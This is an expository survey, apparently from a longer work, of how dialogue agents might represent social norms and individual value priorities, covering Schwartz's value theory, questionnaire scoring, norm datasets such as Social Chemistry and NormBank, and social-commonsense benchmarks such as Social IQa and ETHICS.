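# Representing social norms and individual value priorities for dialogue agents

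## Social norms, personal values and value priorities

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people, such as a customer-service chatbot or a general assistant built on a large language model. People ask these agents many questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether to forgive a friend, how to share the care of a parent, or whether to change careers. To respond sensibly, an agent needs information about social norms, which researchers have tried to provide by gathering large collections of everyday moral judgments. It also needs information about the person asking, for which these collections are much less helpful. In *VALUENET*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) pointed out that nobody had clearly shown how an agent could use knowledge of social norms to estimate what a given user cares about most.

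Suppose that two users, Ruth and Omar, ask the same assistant whether to leave a stable job at the family firm and start their own business. A norm collection might contain several relevant rules of thumb (short sentences that judge an action), such as "It is good to support your family's business" or "You shouldn't quit a job without a plan". Ruth and Omar get the same rules because the rules don't depend on who is asking. But Ruth cares most about making her own choices, while Omar cares most about being safe. A reply that focuses on the loss of a steady income addresses Omar's main concern but may seem irrelevant to Ruth.

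### Norms, values and priorities

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave in a kind of situation. A value is a broad goal, such as security or self-direction, that a person holds desirable across situations. Norms and values differ mainly in scope. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) notes that honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Values also differ from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true, and from preferences, which are what a person picks over something else. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) urge researchers to keep these concepts distinct. For example, wanting the corner office is a preference, and it could serve power, achievement or comfort.

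Most people would say that they like both freedom and safety. Ruth and Omar differ in their value priorities, the relative importance each of them gives to different values. Priorities matter because almost any action promotes some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but leave a person with less pleasure, independence and novelty. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example, the argument that social media is good for us because it makes life easier, even if it makes people less polite. Other arguments aside, a reader who accepts this one must rank a comfortable life above politeness. A reader who ranks politeness higher can agree with every factual claim in the argument and still reject it.

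An agent that advises Ruth or Omar could therefore be answering what most people approve of in such a situation, which values the situation involves, or how much this particular user cares about those values. Only the third answer differs between Ruth and Omar. The second is about value relevance, which is how far a situation involves a given value, regardless of who is asking. According to Schwartz, a value contributes to action through both its relevance to the action and its importance to the actor. For example, Omar's concern for security should shape advice about his job, but not the conversion of miles to kilometres. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, separate relevance from importance in their system. A language model judges which values are relevant from the request alone, and a questionnaire supplies the user's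 priorities.

Social norms and personal values are linked through conformity, one of the values in Schwartz's theory, which includes holding back from actions that violate social expectations. People who rank conformity high want to know what others approve of and will give it weight, while people who rank it low may want the same information only to predict what trouble they could face.

### What people think and what is right

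A descriptive judgment reports what people think, and a prescriptive judgment states what is right. Rules of thumb blur this distinction because they are worded as prescriptions ("you shouldn't...") but, taken as data, record what somebody thought. Qiu and colleagues describe Scruples, a dataset of ethical judgments on real-life anecdotes, as motivated by descriptive ethics, the study of the moral views people hold. An agent trained on such data can learn that most of the people sampled disapprove of leaving the family firm, but their disapproval does not establish that leaving is wrong.

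The same caution applies to values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress that the values in Schwartz's theory are descriptive and neither good nor bad in themselves. Omar puts security first, but it does not follow that he ought to keep his job. Basing advice on his priorities requires a further premise, such as that an adviser should respect the priorities of the person advised. That premise is prescriptive, and a survey cannot establish it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Yun and colleagues cite, looks for it in fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than trying to discover the true morality.

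### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most work on values in dialogue agents uses the list of values from a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He derived ten values from three requirements that every society faces: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with one another, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third, because interaction and group life run smoothly only if people restrain impulses that would hurt others.

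Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, sets out the ten values, their four higher-order groups and a later division into nineteen:

| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal | Division in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
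| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | None |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
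| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | None |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The refined theory adds two values that fall between the older groups. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between self-enhancement and conservation. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

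Schwartz arranges the values in a circle: self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition together, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one action can serve both. Seeking success, for instance, tends to go well with seeking status. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping someone who needs it. Ruth and Omar face a conflict between opposing values, since starting a business serves self-direction and stimulation, while staying serves security and perhaps tradition. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience this conflict between openness to change and conservation.

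The circle shows which goals are hard to pursue in the same action, but a person can still care about both. GESIS, a German social-science institute, published figures in 2015 from a European survey of about 54,000 people in 29 countries. Correlations between the openness values and the conservation values ranged only from −0.36 (self-direction with conformity) to −0.07 (stimulation with tradition). An agent that knows Omar ranks security first therefore has weak grounds for concluding that he does not care about independence. He may care about it a good deal, which would explain why he is asking.

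The circle is better at predicting patterns of correlation. If a behaviour or attitude correlates most strongly with tradition, its correlations with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. In the same survey, religiosity correlated at 0.27 with tradition and at −0.14 with hedonism and stimulation, with most of the other values in between. The correlations are small, however. Voluntary work correlated at only 0.06 with benevolence, the value one would most expect to motivate it. With thousands of respondents this finding is reliable, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a particular respondent will volunteer.

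Schwartz's original ten values already covered the whole circle, but he had always regarded it as a continuum, like the circle of colours, and had called his division of it arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen values. They argued that a finer division would explain more, and pointed to cases where the broad values had hidden a difference. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the perception that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it. The older theory had counted both concerns as security. The distinction is also useful for the job question, because Omar is worried about personal security, and an agent told only that he is "high on security" might have drawn on his views on public order instead.

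### From answers to priorities

The standard instrument for the nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes an imaginary person. For example, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that the method is deliberately indirect because many people have never put their values into words but can recognise them in somebody else. The scale has four degrees of likeness and only two of unlikeness because people tend to think it desirable to call values important.

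Scoring takes two steps. For each value, one averages the three answers. Then one subtracts the person's average over all 57 answers, a step known as centring:

*centred score = average for the value − average of all the person's answers*

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a questionnaire with only four values and twelve items, which Ruth and Omar fill in as follows.

| Value | Ruth's answers | Average | Centred | Omar's answers | Average | Centred |
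|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (action) | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Stimulation | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Security (personal) | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
| Tradition | 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| All answers | | 5.0 | | | 3.5 | |

Ruth and Omar both give security an average of 5, but it ranks higher among Omar's values. Ruth rates nearly everything highly, and 5 is her overall average. Omar gives few high ratings, and security is what he cares about most. Tradition, at 4 for both, is the least important of Ruth's four values and the second most important of Omar's. An agent using only the raw ratings would conclude that they care about security equally and might give them the same warning about lost income.

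In this sense, centring turns ratings into priorities. Schwartz centres scores because some people rate most values as important while others keep to the middle of the scale, and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance. A negative score means that a value is less important to this person than their other values, not that it is unwanted. Ruth's −1.0 for tradition, for example, comes from answers around "moderately like me".

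Centring discards the overall level of the ratings, so someone who holds everything dear and someone who cares mildly about everything get the same profile if the gaps between their values are the same. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. With three items per value, changing one answer by one point moves that value's average by a third of a point, which is enough to swap two values that lie close together. Schwartz's comparison of his instruments reports an average reliability of 0.72 for the nineteen scales, with the weakest at 0.48, on a measure where 1 means that a value's items agree perfectly. An agent can put some trust in the top and bottom of a profile like Omar's, but less in the exact order in the middle.

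### Doubts about the theory

The theory defines values as goals that hold across situations, so the questionnaire leaves situations out. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting, such as work or family, may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can reword the instructions to measure them there. This is a problem for an agent because users nearly always ask about a particular setting. Omar may be cautious about money and adventurous in everything else. But answers to questions tied to a setting can reflect current conditions as well as the person. Schwartz cites research on a well-known four-item survey of materialist values, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changed how many respondents counted as materialists, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. An agent should probably treat a general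 profile as a starting guess and revise it based on what the user says about the case at hand.

There is better evidence on whether one list of values fits every culture. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought Schwartz had missed, and the additions correlated with the existing ten as he expected. Kiesel and colleagues, who needed a list for labelling arguments, did find gaps. They added several specific values from other surveys and a new category for objectivity, though most of their annotators' further suggestions fit values already on the list. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and the pooled data reproduced the predicted order around the circle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*,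 recovered all 19 values from 9,590 Chinese participants. However, the average age was below 25 in 19 of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 samples, so in many countries the evidence for universality comes mainly from young adults.

Comparing average scores between countries is less safe. Respondents in different countries may understand an item the same way but differ in how readily they agree with it. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that this can bias such comparisons, but they consider it sound to compare the order in which people rank their values. So an agent may note that Omar puts security above self-direction, but it should hesitate to tell him he is more cautious than people in Brazil.

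## How crowdworkers' judgments become a collection of social norms

Rules of thumb like those that Ruth and Omar would both receive come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 of these rules by showing workers one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations and asking them to write down the norms that came to mind. Workers then labelled each rule, for instance by estimating what share of people would agree with it. The aim was to record the norms people hold rather than derive norms from an ethical theory.

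### From situations to rules

The collection starts from 104,000 situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people share personal stories. Another 30,000 are titles from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The rest are 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby and 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories. Some situations involve a dilemma ("telling my friend and her family to move out"), while others are nearly uneventful ("They had so many questions that I couldn't answer"). Qiu and colleagues later used situations from this collection to build ValueNet.

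The researchers took only the titles of Reddit posts, so workers did not see the text of the posts or the votes in which forum members decide who was right. A worker who reads "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend" cannot tell whether the girlfriend has a cold or a chronic illness. Workers had to imagine a typical case and write rules for it.

Each worker wrote between one and five rules for a situation, following detailed guidelines. A rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, make sense without the situation, and explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as one would to a five-year-old. It also had to be neither too specific nor too vague. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" was too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, but "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores"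 was acceptable. Workers also had to avoid repeating an idea or simply reversing it. The rules average ten words, and about 260,000 of the 292,000 are unique.

This generality lets an agent apply a rule to situations that no worker saw, but it also leaves out most of the circumstances that led the worker to write the rule.

### The twelve attributes

In the next step, which Forbes and colleagues call a breakdown, a worker separates the action from the judgment. "It's good to care for the elderly" becomes the action "caring for the elderly" and the judgment "it's good". The worker then fills in a form, usually for a rule that somebody else wrote. The breakdown has twelve attributes in all, and these are the main ones:

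| Attribute | Question for the worker | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | How does the rule judge the action? | Very bad, bad, expected or OK, good, very good |
| Anticipated agreement | What share of people would probably agree? | Five bands, from almost no one to over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do you, or people you know, feel about the action? | Five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
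| Legality | How legal is the action where you live? | Illegal, tolerated or dependent on circumstances, legal |
| Moral foundations | Which moral concerns fit the rule? | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (any number) |
| Category | What kind of rule is it? | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" |
| Agency | Is the action something you do or something you experience? | Agency, experience |
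| Target | Who in the situation should heed the rule? | The narrator or anyone else mentioned |
| Taking action | Is the person doing this in the situation? | Five steps, from explicitly not to explicitly |

The moral foundations come from a social psychology theory that explains moral judgments through a handful of innate concerns. The other attributes differ in whose view they capture. For social judgment, workers record the judgment stated in the rule, even if they disagree with it. For anticipated agreement, they guess how much other people agree with the rule. For cultural pressure, they report what they feel themselves or see among people they know. The labels therefore depend on who the workers were, and 94% of the 137 had spent at least ten years in the United States. No attribute measures how much the worker, or anybody in the situation, cares about what the rule protects.

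Asking about judgment and pressure separately was useful because the two sometimes differ. Forbes and colleagues multiplied the social judgment (from −2 to 2) by the anticipated agreement (from 0 to 4) and compared the result with cultural pressure. A very bad action that nearly everyone condemns scores −8, while a bad one on which opinion is evenly split scores −2. Cultural pressure mostly rises with this score, since people feel pressed to do what others widely consider good. But workers also labelled some morally neutral actions as subject to strong pressure, and left some morally charged ones to the individual's discretion. The researchers warn that multiplying ranked labels is statistically loose, so the comparison is only an illustration. In Omar's case, most people might consider leaving a family firm morally neutral, but his relatives could still put a lot of pressure on him to stay.

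### Four rules about one punch

Forbes and colleagues give the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and four rules that it could bring to mind. They also specify which person each rule is for. Suppose that workers then chose the labels in the last three columns:

| Rule | Who should heed it | Social judgment | Agreement | Cultural pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person. | The narrator | Very bad | Over 90% | Strong, against |
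| People should not steal from others. | The friend | Very bad | Over 90% | Strong, against |
| It is bad to betray a friend. | The friend | Bad | Over 90% | Against |
| It is OK to want to take revenge. | The narrator | OK | About 50% | Against |

None of these rules directly contradicts another. The friend should not have stolen, the narrator should not have thrown the punch, and wanting revenge is different from taking it. They conflict when someone asks whether the punch was justified, because that question needs a single answer. The theft and the betrayal are reasons to side with the narrator, but he also broke the rule against injuring people.

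In other situations, a person cannot follow all the relevant norms. Someone who wonders whether to call the police on a neighbour is expected both to report crimes and to stay on friendly terms with the people next door, so either choice may break a norm.

Social Chemistry stores such rules without ranking them, and the labels don't settle which rule takes priority in a conflict. In the table above, the rules against injury and theft have identical labels. Even where labels differ, the workers judged each rule on its own. Nearly everyone may agree that injuring people is unacceptable, and many of them may still excuse this particular punch. To find out, one would have to ask people about the whole case.

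A program needs much more information to settle conflicts by itself. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) store each norm with the context where it applies, the behaviour it covers, a verdict (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and the time someone stated it. Their program can also work out whether one behaviour is a special case of another. In their example, Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records, and later says that it may tell her husband which prescriptions she is taking. The permission is later and narrower, so the program treats it as an exception to the ban. If Karli then forbids sharing her records altogether, the new ban cancels the permission.

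This method works because Karli is one person with authority over her own records, so her later statements can replace her earlier ones. The method would not settle the case of the punch, because the worker wrote the four rules in no meaningful order, neither of the narrator's two rules is a special case of the other, and the worker has no authority over the narrator.

People may also disagree about which norm should take priority, so some conflicts may have no clear majority verdict to store. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) asked participants which object a speaker wanted a robot to pick up. When the only relevant norm was to serve with clean kitchen items, 59% of answers named just the object the researchers expected. The figure was 37% when a robot tidying up had to put hazards ahead of dirty items, and 31% for a similar conflict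 in a library. Only eight questions covered these two conflicts, and a further 40 to 44% of answers named the expected object along with others. But the researchers had already dropped questions on which a different object got the most votes, so the full set would probably have shown even less agreement.

### Writing rules for new situations

No collection can cover every situation, so Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write rules for new ones, in a framework they call the Neural Norm Transformer. They joined each training example's situation, rule and rule labels into one string, with a special symbol for each possible label. The model learned to predict this string piece by piece. They left out or reordered parts of the string to teach a single model to write a rule from the situation alone, predict labels, label an existing rule, and write a rule that fits given labels.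 They trained a parallel set of models on actions alone, such as "reporting a crime", and their labels.

They tested two tasks on situations that the models had not seen:

*free choice: P(rule, labels | situation)*

*controlled: P(rule | situation, labels)*

The vertical bar separates what the model produces, on the left, from what it receives, on the right. In the free task, the model picks the labels itself, while in the controlled task it must follow labels that human workers chose for the same situation. For example, given the question about calling the police, the model might write a rule about standing by one's neighbours if the label is "loyalty", or one about reporting crimes if the label is "authority".

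Human raters scored the results for relevance from 1 to 3. A rule drawn at random from the collection scored about 1.2, and a rule copied from the most similar training situation scored 2.0. The best model, T5, scored 2.8 in both tasks. So the Neural Norm Transformer can usually find norms relevant to a new situation.

Getting the models to follow the requested labels was much harder. The next table shows how well raters thought the actions matched their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2 XL followed the requested labels most consistently of the models tested. The last column gives the score for human-written actions, compared with the labels workers had originally assigned to them.

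| Attribute | Random action, requested labels | GPT-2 XL, requested labels | Human-written action, its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Anticipated agreement | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The high scores for legality and agency are little evidence of control, because a random action scores about as well, presumably because most everyday actions are legal and chosen freely. On cultural pressure, GPT-2 XL scores only 0.42, though that is twice as high as chance. Human-written actions don't score much higher, at 0.53, so part of the problem seems to be that raters and workers disagree about how much pressure an action carries. An agent could use such a model to list considerations relevant to a question, but it shouldn't rely on the model to estimate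 how strongly society feels about them.

### Moral Stories: the same goal reached in two ways

A rule of thumb contains a judgment but not the likely results of obeying or breaking it. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) added these in 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Workers received three norms from Social Chemistry and picked one. They then wrote a situation, a goal for one of the characters, an action that achieves the goal while respecting the norm, another that achieves it while breaking the norm, and a likely consequence of each action.

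One story uses the norm that people should keep their pets on a leash. James has an energetic border collie and wants to tire her out so she will be calm at home. If he walks her on the leash for an hour, she comes home exhausted. If he lets her off the leash to run around, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

Both walks would tire the dog, so the difference between them is whether they follow the norm. This makes the stories useful for testing whether a model can connect an action to a rule. When Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell moral from immoral actions, it was right 84% of the time from the action alone and 92% of the time when it also had the norm. These figures are for norms chosen to be unlike those in the training data. Adding the consequences raised accuracy to 99%, but workers tended to give good outcomes to moral actions and bad outcomes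 to immoral ones, so the classifier could succeed just by detecting whether the outcome was good. With the action and its consequence but without the norm, situation or goal, it was still right 98 to 99% of the time.

Predicting consequences also helped models write better actions. When asked to write an action that followed or broke a given norm, a model succeeded in 66% of cases. This rose to 89% when the model drafted several actions, predicted the consequences of the best one, and revised that action based on the prediction, with classifiers choosing among the candidates at each stage.

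However, a model trained on these stories would also learn that respecting norms usually turns out well. Few people in the stories do what others expect and regret it, which Omar may fear will happen to him if he stays at the family firm. The format also leaves out conflicts between norms, since each story has only one, and Emelin and colleagues excluded controversial rules when they chose which ones to offer. The characters can also behave well without giving up their goals. James gets his calm evening either way, but Ruth and Omar will lose something whatever they decide.

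Emelin and colleagues also tested whether a model could infer from the two actions which norm separated them. Raters found 71% of its norms relevant, or 74% when the model was also given the consequences. Current models do better at this kind of task. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to recover norms from scenarios in which nobody has acted yet, somebody follows the norm, or somebody breaks it. On 1,000 narratives from Moral Stories, another language model scored its norms 0.83 out of 1 for agreement with the originals. The same model scored 0.80 without this training and 0.85 when it was instead given three examples in its instructions. A general-purpose model can therefore write a suitable norm with little or no special preparation. Choosing between norms remains a separate problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no explicit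 way to resolve conflicts.

### NormBank: norms with conditions

Social Chemistry and Moral Stories have no systematic way of marking when a norm stops applying. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to supply one in *NORMBANK* by reversing the usual procedure of giving workers a situation and asking for the norms. They started with a behaviour in a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked workers to describe the conditions under which it would be expected, okay or unexpected. They chose these labels over "good" and "bad" to describe regularities in social life without passing moral judgment.

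The types of condition follow the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. A condition can describe a person's role, such as customer or waiter, or an attribute, such as age or religion. It can also describe the setting's environment, such as how crowded or noisy it is, or what else the person is doing at the time. The language model GPT-3 generated possible roles and behaviours for each setting, and workers in the United States built the conditions from menus or typed in their own. The resulting collection has 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

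Whether drinking coffee is normal depends on conditions such as the person's role and the setting. It is normal for a customer in a café, but unexpected for a barista on shift in the same café or a child in a classroom. A rule of thumb such as "It's okay to drink coffee" would apply to all three cases and be wrong in two of them.

An agent cannot avoid this by checking the conditions one at a time. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Systems that judge a behaviour without its context are prone to mistakes. Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments, classified breathing heavily as inappropriate, though it is normal for athletes running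 on a track.

The added detail makes it harder for people to agree. When Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check a sample of the human-written entries, a majority considered only 55% of them fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, but another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Conditions written by a later version of GPT-3 did slightly better, at 61%, though the researchers noticed that it tended to produce typical cases, which are easier to get right. A classifier trained on the collection chose the correct label out of three for 75% of new combinations of setting and behaviour. This is accurate enough for suggesting further entries, but an agent that relied on it would misjudge one case in four.

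### The missing field

For the job question, NormBank could record that the person works for relatives, has savings and has no children to support, each of which might change what other people expect. But Ruth and Omar could match on all of these conditions and still want different things, and none of the three collections has a field for how much the person values what is at stake.

In Social Chemistry, the attribute closest to an individual's value priorities is cultural pressure, which records what a worker feels about an action in general. It doesn't show whether the man who threw the punch cares more about his friendship or his property. Moral Stories records what James wants, but not how much he wants it or whether he would accept a restless dog to keep other people safe.

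NormBank comes somewhat closer. In one entry, an adult may smoke a cigar in a limousine if the car's rules don't forbid it, the companion is not a young child, and the companion isn't bothered by smoke. The last condition depends on an individual's attitude, but it covers only one habit and allows only a yes or a no, so it cannot represent someone who dislikes smoke but would rather put up with it than spoil the evening. It also describes the companion's attitude, although the person asking for advice may well be the smoker.

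A collection of norms can describe what is socially acceptable without this information. Theft, for example, doesn't become acceptable because the thief ranks power highly. The missing information matters when a developer uses the collection to advise a particular person. Zhang and colleagues warn that a recognised practice can conflict with somebody's preferences, and recommend letting users contest a norm or decline advice that relies on it. Users must then notice for themselves that the advice doesn't suit them.

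Workers could not fill the gap by adding "cares most about security" to NormBank's list of attributes either, because their answers would show what observers expect of cautious people in general. Omar needs an answer that reflects his own priorities, which an agent can only learn from information about him.

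## What the social commonsense benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and an agreed scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Several benchmarks cover social norms or social commonsense, the everyday knowledge of people's motives, reactions and expectations of one another. Their answer keys are based on people's judgments, which often differ.

Suppose that 50 people judge whether it is acceptable to leave a family firm and start a business, and that 30 approve while 20 disapprove. A test could require a model to name the majority view, which measures whether it knows the norm. It could instead require the model to estimate the 60–40 split, or to predict how one particular person would answer. If the test only counts the majority view, a model that predicts approval gets full marks even though it contradicts 20 of the 50 people, and it would get the same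 marks if all 50 had approved.

### Questions with one correct answer

In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) tested whether models can work out why people do things and how they react. The benchmark, usually written Social IQa, has 37,588 questions about everyday scenes, each with three possible answers. In one scene, Alex has just cooked and spills the food all over the floor. The model must choose whether she will want to taste it, mop up, or run around in the mess. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) explains that six of the nine kinds of question concern the person who acts and three concern the other people involved.

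Crowdworkers wrote the scenes, questions and answers, starting from a collection of short events with their causes and effects. To get wrong answers that sounded natural, the researchers also had workers answer a different question about the same scene. If Alex spills something, "having slippery hands" explains what happened before the spill, so it is a wrong but natural-sounding answer to what Alex wants to do next. Other workers then picked the best of the three answers to each question, and the researchers dropped any question without a majority choice. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the majority's answer.

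At launch, the best model (BERT-large) scored 64.5%, compared with 84.4% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Some of its success came from the wording of the answers, since a version that saw only the answers still scored 45.5% on the development set. BERT-large also confused the people in a scene. For example, when Alex beat Aubrey at arm wrestling, it chose a feeling for Alex that suited the loser. These results don't show how well current models, which are far larger, would do.

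A high score on Social IQa shows that a model can predict what people usually want and feel. In another question, Sydney wakes up ready to start the day and gets dressed, and the model must choose between bed, the pool and work as the next step. Work is a sensible guess, but Sydney could be going to the pool. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that people who give up a steady job are usually nervous and still be wrong about Ruth, who might be relieved.

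*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which tests judgments of right and wrong. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four draw on traditions in moral philosophy, and the fifth covers everyday moral intuition.

| Part | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason justifies treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves | An applicant's red hair should make no difference to a hiring decision |
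| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse cancels a request, or whether a duty belongs to a role | A teacher should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner |
| Virtue ethics | Whether behaviour shows a given character trait | Holding the lift for a running man is polite |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple is better than eating a detergent capsule |
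| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | Breaking into a building is wrong |

Workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other workers labelled them again, and the researchers discarded examples on which they disagreed too often. The longer stories in the commonsense part come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering makes the answer key reliable, but a high score reflects performance only on cases that few people dispute.

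The scores need careful reading because the parts use different scoring rules. In commonsense morality, each scenario counts separately. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, a model scores only if it gets a whole group of related examples right. Guessing gets a group of four yes-or-no examples right about 6% of the time ((1/2)⁴), compared with 50% for a single scenario. Guessing averages 24.2% across the five parts. The best model at launch, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one, from which the researchers had removed many examples that models could solve through superficial cues.

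Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories that had split the voters, to test whether models were less confident about them. Given one disputed story and one clear story, the best of three models was less confident about the disputed one 69% of the time. The other two were less confident about it 56% and 58% of the time, and chance is 50%. Models that did fairly well on clear cases were therefore poor at identifying unclear ones. An agent with this weakness could present a contested opinion to Omar as though everybody shared it.

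### Ranking situations by utility

The utilitarian part of ETHICS comes closest to measuring what people care about. The model gives each situation *s* a number *U(s)*, its utility, which should be higher for more pleasant situations. The test then compares pairs. If workers found *s₁* more pleasant than *s₂*, the model is correct when *U(s₁) > U(s₂)*. In training, it minimises this loss:

*loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

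The function σ turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability that the first situation is the better one. If the better situation's number is one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the better situation's number and lowers the worse one's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every number would not change it.

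ALBERT-xxlarge ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, or 67.4% on the harder test. A model can order most pairs correctly without its utilities being a sound measure of well-being. Another model, RoBERTa-large, assigned a higher utility to winning $100,000 (15.2) than to winning $101,000 (14.9), and assigned 0.2 to a half-full cup and −1.7 to a half-empty one.

For Ruth and Omar, the larger problem is whose utility the numbers represent. Workers ranked the situations from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, and the researchers removed cases with substantial disagreement. Almost everyone prefers the apple to the detergent, but Ruth might rank "I quit my job and opened a shop" above "I kept my steady job" while Omar ranks them the other way round. No single function *U* can give both orders, and the researchers would probably have removed the pair. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese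 dataset with the same five categories, also labels one situation in each pair as better for well-being, so it too allows only one order per pair.

### Applying a norm that nobody mentions

ETHICS tells the model that it is making a moral judgment, but in conversation people often rely on norms without mentioning them. Abrams and colleagues studied people's answers and found limited agreement when norms conflict. They used the scenes from that study to build a test for language models called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). In one scene, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are within reach. The expected answer is the clean mug, because people should cook with clean things. If Jordan were cleaning up, the same words would probably mean a dirty one.

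The researchers wrote 120 scenes and kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 scenes, which people did not check again. A model's score is the share of scenes in which it picks the expected object. The next table shows percentage scores for four of the twelve models. The formal description gives the same scene in logical notation, and the last column adds a list of all the norms in the test.

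| Model | Scene only | With formal description | With formal description and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of these norms but can follow them when told. This is plausible, but the scenes are ambiguous, and people often chose other objects or several at once. When given the norms, GPT-4.1 matched the researchers' expectations much more closely than people did. Some of the "errors" in the first column may therefore be interpretations that many people would share. Most of the models were also small, and all date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

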